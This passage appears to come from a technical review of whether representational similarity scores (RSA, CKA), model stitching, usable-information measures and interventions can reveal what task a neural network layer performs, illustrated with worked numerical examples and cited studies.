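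Models that are relatively similar on one image set tend to be relatively similar on another. But at the average correlation between image sets, scores on one set account for only about 57% of the variation in scores on another. Scores on the aircraft and medical images correlated least with the rest. Pairs of models with very high or very low average similarity had stable scores, while pairs in the middle varied most between image sets. This is a problem for matching, because the leading candidates for a layer's task will often have middling scores.

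Ciernik and colleagues divided the models by training objective. Scores were most consistent across image sets between self-supervised models, and least consistent between classifiers and models trained on images with captions. Model size made some difference, but the choice between convolutional networks and transformers made little. They suggest that models trained with labels or captions learn categories that don't carry over to images without those categories. They also suggest that the layer they took from self-supervised models may be further from the model's task, which could explain the result.

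However, Ciernik and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of objective and training data are hard to separate in their models. Only the models trained with captions had learned from the very largest collections, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, an extended version of ImageNet, was a classifier. They found that the size of the training set had little effect on the consistency when the collections were large and diverse, but that less diverse training data changed it noticeably. The Taskonomy networks learned only from indoor scenes, so their similarities may be less stable than those of the 64 models.

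A network's match to brain responses can disappear when the images change. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, used RSA to compare 14 convolutional networks with human fMRI responses. The networks could fully capture the lower-level representation of real-world objects but not that of artificial objects, although the same brain regions process both. The results were similar across architectures and training. If the study had used only real objects, the networks would have seemed to fully explain the early regions. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* notes that researchers often test predictions on images from a single domain, such as photographs of natural objects, which leaves such failures undetected.

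Some images are also better than others at telling networks apart. Han and colleagues measured this with an index:

index = (score of the right candidate − mean score of the others) / (score of the right candidate + mean score of the others)

If the right architecture scores 0.80 and the others average 0.60, the index is 0.20/1.40 = 0.14. The index was higher for photographs and synthetic objects than for images of textures and noise, even in early layers, where one might expect textures to be most informative. Photographs from the web worked at least as well as ImageNet's, although the targets had trained on ImageNet. This suggests that test images should be natural but need not come from the target's training data.

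The result for textures is less certain because that set had only 135 images, while each of the others had at least 3,000. For 135 images and layers of 3,000 units, the formula for random data gives an ordinary CKA of about 0.96 even between unrelated layers, which leaves little room for candidates' scores to differ.

### Do capable networks converge?

Mismatches between references would matter less if all good networks ended up with the same representation. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which predicts something close to this. According to Ciernik and colleagues, the hypothesis is that large, general-purpose models converge to a shared representation as their performance improves, whatever their objective and whether they learn from images or text.

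*Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys the evidence that neural networks converge on similar representations. Wider networks learn more similar representations than narrow ones, and networks that generalize well resemble each other across seeds more than networks that have memorized their training data. Researchers have also connected the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with the same structure but different training, using a small trained layer in between, and lost little performance. Networks trained with and without labels have very similar middle layers, although their last layers differ.

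In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) broke down the representations of networks with different architectures, tasks and training data into separate dimensions, and measured how well each dimension recurred in other networks. The dimensions that recurred most also best matched human fMRI responses. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of these dimensions had little effect on its representational similarity to the brain.

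Other results suggest that convergence is incomplete. On ImageNet, Ciernik and colleagues found many pairs of models that both classified well but had quite different representations. On image sets from a single domain, such as flowers, models that classified well tended to have similar representations, and they concluded that the hypothesis holds for some kinds of images and not others. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compared classifiers by the part of their representations that matters for classification. Networks from the same family were much more alike than networks from different families, and training on the same images did not make them all converge.

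Mehrer and colleagues found that copies of a network with different seeds were most alike after the first pass through the training images and became less alike as their accuracy improved. This is the opposite of convergence, but the networks were small and learned ten categories, whereas the hypothesis concerns large models with broad training. The finding and the hypothesis could both be true if smaller networks have room for only some of the features that a larger one can represent together.

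Larger models usually have wider layers, which inflate ordinary CKA. Similarity that increases with model size is therefore evidence of convergence only if it increases relative to the score for shuffled inputs.

Huh and colleagues used a different measure, the share of an input's nearest neighbors that two models have in common. Its chance level depends on the number of inputs instead of the layers' width. With ten neighbors, two unrelated layers share about 1% of them on average if there are 1,000 inputs and about 10% if there are 100. A score of 10% is therefore about ten times the chance level with 1,000 inputs but no better than chance with 100.

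### Why convergence would hide the task

Convergence would make it harder to identify a layer's task, because every reference network would match the target well. Suppose the variation in each network's RDM has three independent parts: one shared by all networks, one from the task and one from the seed. The correlation between two networks' RDMs is then the sum of the parts they have in common. The table compares two invented cases in which the target has the same task as one reference network but not the other.

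| | Little convergence | Strong convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by all networks | 50% | 85% |
| From the task | 30% | 5% |
| From the seed | 20% | 10% |
| Correlation with the same-task reference | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Correlation with the other reference | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Unique variance of the same-task reference | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Unique variance of the other reference | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Strong convergence raises both correlations, so each match looks stronger, but it shrinks the right task's lead from 0.30 to 0.05. A lead that small could disappear with a different seed or set of images.

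A researcher could remove the shared part by averaging the RDMs of many networks with different tasks and subtracting the multiple of this average that best fits each RDM. If the average captured the shared part perfectly, the same-task reference would correlate with the target at 0.60 in the first case and 0.33 in the second, while the other reference would have zero correlation in both. The remaining same-task correlation depends on how large the task's part is compared with the seed's. In comparisons with the brain, this correction has the same weakness as unique variance, because it discards the shared features that account for much of a network's match to the visual cortex.

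Researchers can also look at what two networks share instead of relying on the similarity score. In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) break down each network's activations into concepts, which are groups of image patches that produce similar activations. They test how well one network's activations predict the other's concepts. In their illustration, both networks represent sky in the background, but only one represents the tail of a blue jay well. If a target layer and a scene classifier mainly shared a concept such as "bright upper half", a researcher would have reason to doubt that the match concerns scenes.

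### Designs that isolate the task

The most direct protection is to use reference networks that differ only in their task. They share the same architecture, photographs and number of training steps, as well as less visible settings such as how the images are randomly altered. If the target's architecture is known, the references should have it too, since Han and colleagues' results suggest that an architecture mismatch lowers the score even when the tasks match.

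Each task also needs several networks trained from different random seeds. Mehrer and colleagues recommend treating networks like the participants in an experiment and basing conclusions on groups of them. A researcher can then test whether the scene classifiers as a group match the target better than the distance estimators, and compare the difference between the groups with the spread within each.

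Matched references with a single architecture still leave open whether the ranking is peculiar to that architecture. A *crossed design* answers this by training every task in every architecture. Suppose the target is a convolutional network and the scores, averaged over seeds, are:

| Task | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Scene classification | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Distance estimation | 0.55 | 0.41 |

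Scene classification scores 0.07 higher than distance estimation in both columns, and the convolutional networks score 0.14 higher than the transformers in both rows, so architecture has twice the effect of task. If the only references had been a scene-classifying transformer (0.48) and a distance-estimating convolutional network (0.55), the researcher would have chosen the wrong task. If scene classification led in one column and distance estimation in the other, the researcher should name neither task, because the result would depend on the architecture.

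Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, applied the same idea to other factors. They trained a family of DINOv3 models, which are self-supervised transformers for images, systematically varied the model, the amount of training and the type of images, and compared the models with the human brain. Because they trained all the models with the same kind of self-supervised objective, their results can't be used to rank tasks, but a researcher could add the task as another factor.

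Crossing eighteen tasks with three architectures and five seeds would require 270 networks. The researcher could begin with one architecture, then cross only the two leading tasks with all three architectures and five seeds, which would take 30. Small reference networks would reduce the computation further, since Dwivedi and Roig found that they gave nearly the same rankings as large ones.

The test should include more than one set of images, and at least one should be unlike the references' training photographs. It also helps to include images that the candidates would group differently. For example, photographs of narrow and deep kitchens and bedrooms would separate a scene classifier, which should group them by room, from a distance estimator, which should group them by depth. If every kitchen were narrow and every bedroom deep, the two networks could have almost the same RDM. Han and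 colleagues likewise suggest designing images to distinguish between architectures instead of measuring the overall fit.

Finally, as a positive control, the researcher can run the procedure on targets whose task is known. Han and colleagues ran a similar control with known architectures instead of tasks. Their index compares the right candidate's score with the mean of the others, which can hide a close competitor, so the lead over the second-best candidate is more informative. For example, if the right candidate scores 0.80 and six others average 0.60, the index is 0.14 even if one of the six scores 0.79.

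A control that uses targets with known tasks must be as difficult as the real case. For example, if the unknown layer comes from a transformer trained on web images and the references are convolutional networks trained on images of rooms, the known targets should also be transformers trained on web images. Han and colleagues gave the right candidate the same architecture and training data as the target, a setup they call unrealistically ideal. When Dwivedi and Roig changed the photographs and the size of the network, several references scored higher than the one trained on the target's own task.

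Suppose a researcher does this for 18 tasks, and the procedure ranks a network from the right group first for 16 of the known targets but identifies the exact task for only 7. Guessing would identify about one task correctly, so the procedure clearly detects something about the task. For an unknown layer, the researcher can name the group with some confidence, but the top-ranked task would be wrong more often than right.

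## Does a high similarity score show that a layer performs the task?

A well-controlled comparison can show that a layer arranges images much as a network trained to estimate distance does. The stronger conclusion that the layer itself estimates distance combines three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | What it means | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | The layer arranges inputs as the reference network does | Compare their RDMs |
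| Information | A later stage could work out distance from the layer's activations | Train a readout, such as a linear probe, to predict distance |
| Use | The network's output depends on that information | Change the activations and observe the output |

If the network uses information about distance from a layer, the layer must contain that information. Otherwise, none of the claims implies another. A layer may contain information about distance that the rest of the network ignores, for example because the next layer gives zero weight to the units that carry it. The network may also use information that accounts for so little of the layer's activity that it barely affects the RDM. And a layer that responds only to brightness may have the RDM of a distance estimator if the deep rooms in the test photographs happen to be dark.

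### The same function with different RDMs

Suppose a small network receives two numbers for each photograph, one for the type of room (½ for a kitchen, −½ for a bedroom) and one for depth (½ for a deep room, −½ for a shallow one). Its task is to output both numbers. In network A, the hidden layer passes them on unchanged. In network B, the hidden layer multiplies the room number by 4 and divides the depth number by 4, and the output layer reverses both changes. The two networks give the same output for every input, but their hidden layers have different distances between photographs:

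| The two photographs differ in | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Room only | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Depth only | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Both | 1.41 | 4.01 |

We can compare networks A and B with two reference networks, one that distinguishes only rooms and one that distinguishes only depths. Network A's RDM has a Pearson correlation of 0.50 with each reference network's RDM. Network B's RDM has a correlation of 1.00 with the room network's and −0.50 with the depth network's. A researcher who examined only network B would conclude that its hidden layer classifies rooms and has nothing to do with depth, even though the network outputs the correct depth every time.

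*Not all solutions are created equal* shows that in linear networks like these, with two layers of weights, the hidden layer can have almost any table of similarities between inputs while the network still reaches the lowest possible error. In one illustration, the hidden representations form the shape of an elephant.

The freedom disappears if the network must also keep its hidden activations and output weights as small as possible, because the training data then fully determine the similarity table. They also determine it if both sets of weights must be as small as possible, but the table is generally different. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore score below 1 even when the training data determine each network's table.

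Noise can give a network a reason to keep these numbers small, but only some noise does. Noise in the inputs passes through both layers, so the error it adds depends only on the overall mapping from input to output. Networks A and B have the same mapping and suffer equally. Noise in the weights is different. The output weights multiply any noise in the first layer's weights, and the hidden activations multiply any noise in the output weights. With the noise suitably scaled, the part of the added error that depends on the choice of solution is proportional to

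‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X is the table of inputs, W₁ and W₂ are the two layers' weights, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of a table's squared entries. For the four photographs, this comes to 2 + 2 = 4 in network A and about 16 + 16 = 32 in network B, so weight noise costs network B eight times as much. Networks that minimize the effect of weight noise must have the arrangement that the task determines, while networks that minimize the effect of input noise can have almost any. Good performance on new data doesn't restrict the arrangement either.

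The paper simulated networks that moved at random among equally good solutions. The RSA scores between two networks fluctuated unpredictably when the solutions' arrangements were unrestricted, whether or not the networks had the same function, but stayed constant among restricted solutions of a single type.

Nonlinear networks have much of the same freedom. The paper describes a network with 1,024 hidden units trained to recognize handwritten digits. Its hidden activations for 1,024 training images were then reshaped to resemble a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted label for any training image. Another experiment altered trained networks in four ways that preserved their outputs exactly, such as adding units that have no effect on later layers. Three of the four types of altered network lost accuracy faster than the originals when noise was added to their weights.

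### A code that can turn without losing anything

Stretching a representation, as in network B, is a fairly drastic change. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that a much milder change can also alter the similarities.

Their example has four neurons that respond to the direction of a stimulus, such as an arrow. The neurons' preferred directions are 90° apart. Each neuron's activation is the cosine of the angle between the arrow and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative. They vary only φ, the angle by which all four preferred directions turn together. The table shows the activations for four arrows.

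| Arrow | φ = 0° | φ = 30° | φ = 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.87, 0, 0, 0.50 | 0.71, 0, 0, 0.71 |
| 90° | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.87, 0, 0 | 0.71, 0.71, 0, 0 |
| 180° | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0.50, 0.87, 0 | 0, 0.71, 0.71, 0 |
| 270° | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0.50, 0.87 | 0, 0, 0.71, 0.71 |

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth measure similarity by the dot product, which multiplies two lists of activations position by position and adds up the results. For arrows 90° apart, the dot product equals sin φ × cos φ, which is 0 at φ = 0°, 0.43 at 30° and 0.50 at 45°. It is always 0 for opposite arrows and 1 for an arrow with itself.

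An RDM based on 1 minus Pearson's correlation also changes. At φ = 0°, every pair of arrows has a dissimilarity of 1.33, so the RDM does not show that the arrows form a circle. At 45°, the dissimilarity is 1 for neighboring arrows and 2 for opposite ones.

The neurons nevertheless specify the arrow's direction equally well at every φ. Neuron 1's activation minus neuron 3's is the cosine of the angle between the arrow and neuron 1's preferred direction, and neuron 2's minus neuron 4's is the sine. Together these determine the direction exactly, and a linear readout only has to rotate the result by φ.

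In general, turning the code preserves all the dot products only if it rotates or reflects the whole cloud of points. Here it does neither, because each neuron's activation can't go below zero.

The size of the effect depends on the code. With eight neurons of the same type, spaced 45° apart, the dot product for two arrows at right angles varies only between 0.25 and 0.35 of an arrow's dot product with itself. Large populations of broadly tuned neurons should therefore be less affected than this example suggests. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth note that the choice of test stimuli can also hide or exaggerate the effect. The codes are equivalent only for tasks that treat all directions alike. If a task required finer distinctions near the vertical, φ would affect performance.

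Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also found this effect in networks trained to encode images, so it isn't limited to codes designed by hand. They showed that ordinary training can make such codes drift, which changes their RDMs over time. Two saved versions of one network could therefore have different RDMs even though nothing relevant to the task had changed.

### Similar RDMs from different features

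Networks can also have similar RDMs while relying on different image features. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) calls this the *mimic effect*. It occurs when two features vary together, so that images similar in one are also similar in the other. For example, if glossy objects in the test set tend to be round, a system that responds only to gloss and one that responds only to shape can have much the same RDM.

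They demonstrated the effect with image classifiers of the same architecture, trained on the ten categories of CIFAR-10. They trained one on ordinary images and the others on images with a single added colored pixel whose position revealed the category. The networks trained with the pixel classified images perfectly when it was present and performed near chance without it, so they had learned to rely almost entirely on it.

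The RSA scores depended on the positions of the pixels. In one version, Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels for two categories close together if the ordinary network represented those categories similarly. On images with the pixels, the RSA score between this version's network and the ordinary network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The scores were much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated to the ordinary network's category similarities or reversed them.

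They then repeated the experiment with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, using a small patch instead of a pixel. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the cortex as well as a network trained on ImageNet and the unmodified images.

Dujmović and colleagues argue that natural categories have a structure similar to the one they created by deliberately placing pixels. Dogs and cats resemble each other in shape, color and texture, and differ from airplanes and ships in all three. A network that relied on texture could therefore group the categories much as one that relied on shape would. This makes the mimic effect plausible in ordinary image sets, although the near-ceiling scores came from pixel positions chosen to produce them.

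The experiment also suggests that changing the test images can reveal the effect. On images without the pixel, all the pixel networks had low similarity scores with the ordinary one. A researcher who suspects that brightness explains a match with a distance estimator can check by including bright deep rooms and dark shallow ones in the test set.

### Why simple features can dominate an RDM

We chose weights that made Network B emphasize rooms, but ordinary training can produce a similar imbalance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to report two features of its input, an easy one that was a linear function of the input and a hard one that was highly nonlinear. The network reported both perfectly on new inputs, but in the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only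 about 5%.

Suppose the two features are independent and the remaining 45% of the variance is spread thinly over many directions. By a rough calculation, the layer's CKA is then about 0.99 with a reference layer that represents only the easy feature and about 0.10 with one that represents only the hard feature.

The RSA scores showed the same imbalance. Networks trained on both features scored as very similar to networks trained only on the easy feature and very different from those trained only on the hard one. A match with the easy-feature network would correctly indicate that the layer represents the easy feature. But a researcher would be wrong to take the low score with the hard-feature network as evidence that the layer doesn't perform the hard task.

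Lampinen and colleagues attribute the imbalance partly to the order in which networks learn features. Networks tend to learn easy features first, and the features they learn first take up more of the representation. Training on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but didn't eliminate it.

A network can compute a nonlinear feature in more ways than a linear one. For example, it could detect whether exactly one of two inputs is on by using different sets of intermediate features, which discard different information and so arrange the inputs differently. A large layer may mix several of these solutions, which spreads the feature over many directions, and separately trained networks may use different mixtures.

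This second reason creates a problem for noise ceilings. Networks trained on several hard features were less similar to one another than to networks trained on several easy ones. A researcher who used the similarity between the hard-task networks as a ceiling would be counting differences between valid solutions as noise, and an easy-task network would exceed that ceiling even though it can't perform the hard tasks.

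Changing the similarity measure doesn't clearly solve the problem. The experiments showed similar biases with cosine similarity, which depends less directly on variance. Giving every direction equal weight would create another bias, because most directions in the small network's layer had no effect on its output.

Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases in convolutional networks and transformers. Features that are more common in the training data also take up more of the representation, even when they are no simpler. If a target layer has several functions, the best-matching reference network may therefore be the one trained on the simplest or most common of them.

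### When does a match reflect function?

Many of these counterexamples needed deliberate construction. Someone had to reshape activations into elephants or place pixels to copy an existing RDM.

Ordinary training may instead tend to produce informative arrangements. *Not all solutions are created equal* cites research suggesting that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, tends to find solutions with properties such as small weights. Those are the solutions in which the task determines the RDM. In the paper, the digit network trained from small initial weights had a task-specific arrangement until the researchers changed it. This tendency of gradient descent would also help explain why separately trained networks often have similar arrangements.

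Similarity is also mathematically linked to function. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that a measure from the same family as CKA can give an upper limit on the error that results from connecting one model's representation to another model's later stages. This limit is lower when the representations align better.

Lampinen and colleagues, who produced the most troubling counterexample, also partly defend the method. The network trained on both features resembled the easy-feature network because it performed some of the same computation. The easy feature also affected the first network's behavior, so the match correctly identified part of what that network did.

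A high similarity score is better evidence that a layer shares something with the reference network than a low score is that it doesn't. If a layer strongly matches a network trained to estimate distance, a researcher has good reason to test next whether the layer estimates distance too. The match doesn't replace that test, and weak matches with networks trained on other tasks don't rule those tasks out.

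### Joining the front of one network to the back of another

Similarity scores can change when a network's function stays the same. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) also cites two studies in which the scores did not detect changes that strongly affected performance. Model stitching tests more directly whether one network can use another's representation.

The researcher connects the first part of one network, the sender, to the last part of another, the receiver, with a small new layer called the stitch. The stitch is usually limited to a linear transformation plus a constant, so it can translate between the two representations without doing much computation itself. The researcher freezes the sender and receiver, trains the stitch on the task, and compares the combined network's accuracy with that of the receiver's original network. To test a target layer for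 distance estimation, for example, the researcher would use the target network up to that layer as the sender and the rest of a distance-estimating network as the receiver.

*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) recommends stitching because its results are in interpretable units, such as accuracy. It acknowledges that stitching requires more computation than CKA and that connecting different architectures needs a careful choice of stitch.

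In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) could stitch a late layer of one small image network (the sender) to a much earlier layer of another (the receiver) and still get high accuracy. They suspected that the stitch produced a representation that differed from the one the receiver normally gets but happened to give similar results.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) showed in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that this can fail badly. They joined networks with nothing relevant in common. They also replaced the sender with one random pattern per class, adding noise to create many examples. The table gives the accuracy with the stitch just before the receiver's final classifier.

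| Sender | Receiver | Combined accuracy | Receiver's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on plain patches of color | Classifier of gray handwritten digits | 100% | 99.0% |
| Classifier of photographs | Classifier of birdsong | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Random patterns with added noise | Classifier of photographs | 100% | 76.1% |

In each case, the combined network was performing the sender's task. In the first row, for example, the images contained only colors, and the stitch learned to translate each color into a digit. By the usual standard, the sender and receiver are compatible if the combined network is at least as accurate as the receiver alone, but these images contained no digits.

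Smith and colleagues think the stitch worked because the sender's activations formed well-separated clusters, so it only had to move each cluster to a place that the receiver maps to some class. Accuracy fell when they added more noise to the random patterns, which made the clusters overlap. A successful stitch may therefore show little more than that a simple readout can separate the classes, which a successful probe also shows.

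A failed stitch is also hard to interpret, because a good translation may exist that training didn't find. The birdsong combination reached only 15.4% with the stitch before the first main block of layers, but Smith and colleagues trained every stitch in these harder tests for a fixed time and didn't tune the settings.

A stricter approach trains the stitch to reproduce the receiver's own activations instead of the correct answers. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) point out that this can be too strict, because it penalizes differences that wouldn't affect the output of the receiver's later layers. They propose testing whether the two networks are also insensitive to the same changes.

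For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until its representation in the sender matches the image's almost exactly. They then train the stitch on these artificial images, using the receiver's own responses to them as the target, and test the combined network on normal images.

If the sender responds only to color and the receiver only to the shape of a digit, an artificial image will have the right color but no recognizable digit. The receiver's response to it then contains no information about the digit in the original, so the stitch can't learn a translation that works on normal images. If both networks respond to shape, the artificial image will keep the shape and the stitch can succeed. Athanasiadis and colleagues found that this version gave more sensible results for networks that relied on different features. It also showed that networks trained to resist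 deliberately misleading changes to images are less similar to ordinary networks than standard stitching had suggested.

### Measuring usable information

Whether the answer to a task can be read from a layer depends partly on the readout. Suppose a layer has two units, each either on or off, and the task is to say whether exactly one is on. A linear readout can't give the right answer for all four combinations, but a readout with a hidden layer can.

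Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, use a measure that makes this dependence explicit. *Usable information* is how much a layer reduces the uncertainty of the best predictor from a chosen family, such as all linear readouts:

usable information = uncertainty without the layer − uncertainty with the layer

In the two-unit example, the uncertainty about the answer without the layer is 1 bit, because the two answers are equally likely. A linear readout leaves it at 1 bit, so the layer has no linearly usable information. A readout with its own hidden layer can reduce it to zero, so the layer has 1 bit of usable information for that family of readouts.

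Almudévar and Ortega show that stitching measures the task information that the receiver's layer has and the sender's layer lacks, given the stitches allowed. This quantity is the combined network's prediction error minus the receiver's own error, or zero if the combined network does at least as well as the receiver.

A zero gap in one direction doesn't mean the layers are equivalent. Any layer can be connected forward to a later layer of its own network, because the network already contains the necessary transformation, but the reverse connection may fail if the later layer has discarded information. The score is therefore the lower of two ratios, one for each direction, of the combined accuracy to the receiver's own accuracy. For example, if a target layer gives a distance estimator's decoder 95% of its usual accuracy, but the distance estimator's layer gives the target network's later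 stages only 60% of theirs, the score is 0.60. The target layer has most of what the distance task needs, but its own network also needs something that the distance estimator's layer doesn't provide.

They also prove that representational similarity, defined here as two layers containing exactly the same information about the input, guarantees functional similarity on every task whose answer depends only on the input. This is consistent with the counterexamples because a high RSA or CKA score doesn't establish that two layers contain the same information. For example, in the experiments that Lampinen and colleagues describe, the layer that represented both features closely resembled one trained only on the easy feature.

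Measuring usable information doesn't distinguish between features that always occur together in the data. If every 7 in a data set is blue and no other digit is, a layer that represents only color has all the information needed to identify the 7s. The measurement also doesn't show whether the network uses the information that a readout can find.

### Changing the layer and observing the output

To test whether a network uses the information in a layer, a researcher has to change the layer's activity and check whether the output changes. Network B's RDM matched the room network's perfectly. If we set network B's depth unit to zero for every photograph, its RDM hardly changes and still correlates at 1.00 with the original, but the network can no longer output depth. Removing a large group of units that later layers don't use could have the opposite effect, changing the RDM greatly without affecting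 the output.

If a layer matches a distance estimator, a researcher could find the directions in the layer's activations that contribute most to the match and hold them at their average values. If the layer is used to estimate distance, performance should fall more on tasks that depend on distance than on other tasks. Performance on the distance tasks should also fall more than when the researcher does the same to other directions with equal variance, since damaging any large part of a layer is likely to do some harm.

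Altering the activations gives a more specific prediction than removing them. The researcher could show the network a photograph of a shallow kitchen and replace the activations' values along those directions with the values from a deep kitchen. The network should then behave as if the room were deep while still treating it as a kitchen. Lampinen and colleagues adopt a similar standard for calling a pattern of activity a representation. Researchers must be able to decode the expected information from it reliably, and intervening on it must change behavior in the expected way.

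Interventions can also miss features that matter. Lampinen and colleagues note that researchers usually choose what to alter with regression, clustering or similar tools, which favor features with high variance. A successful intervention then confirms that a prominent feature matters but doesn't reveal the less prominent ones. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the contribution of others, making it appear to be the only cause. They recommend first describing the network's behavior as completely as possible. In their example, this description would show that the easy feature alone couldn't account for both outputs.

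In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) combine interventions with representational similarity to test whether two networks perform a task by the same method. They identify the components of each network that don't affect its behavior on the task, and change those components to create variants that should still use the same method. They then check whether a network's representation is closer to its own variant's or to the other network's, measuring closeness by how well a linear transformation can turn one representation into the other.

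If both networks use the same method, each should be closer about half the time. Sun and Toneva call their score *congruity*. If p is the share of comparisons in which a network's own variant is closer, then

congruity = 1 − |2p − 1|

The score is 1 when p is 0.5, falls to 0.5 when p is 0.75, and reaches 0 when the network's own variant is always closer.

They tested this on transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting the list and two on counting, and made 100 variants of each. Every variant was at least 96% accurate. The average congruity was 0.43 among the sorting solutions but only 0.01 between sorting and counting solutions.

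A similar pattern appeared in two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different components to work out who receives something in a sentence. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

This is good evidence that representations can reveal differences in method that accuracy does not show, as long as the comparison accounts for how much a representation can vary without changing the method. A single similarity score doesn't account for this variation. The test requires knowing which components matter for the task, and finding them in a large network can take considerable work. It also requires a task that both networks are known to perform. If a layer's function is unknown, a researcher would first have to use the similarity scores to choose a candidate task, then find a behavior of the target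 network that depends on that task.
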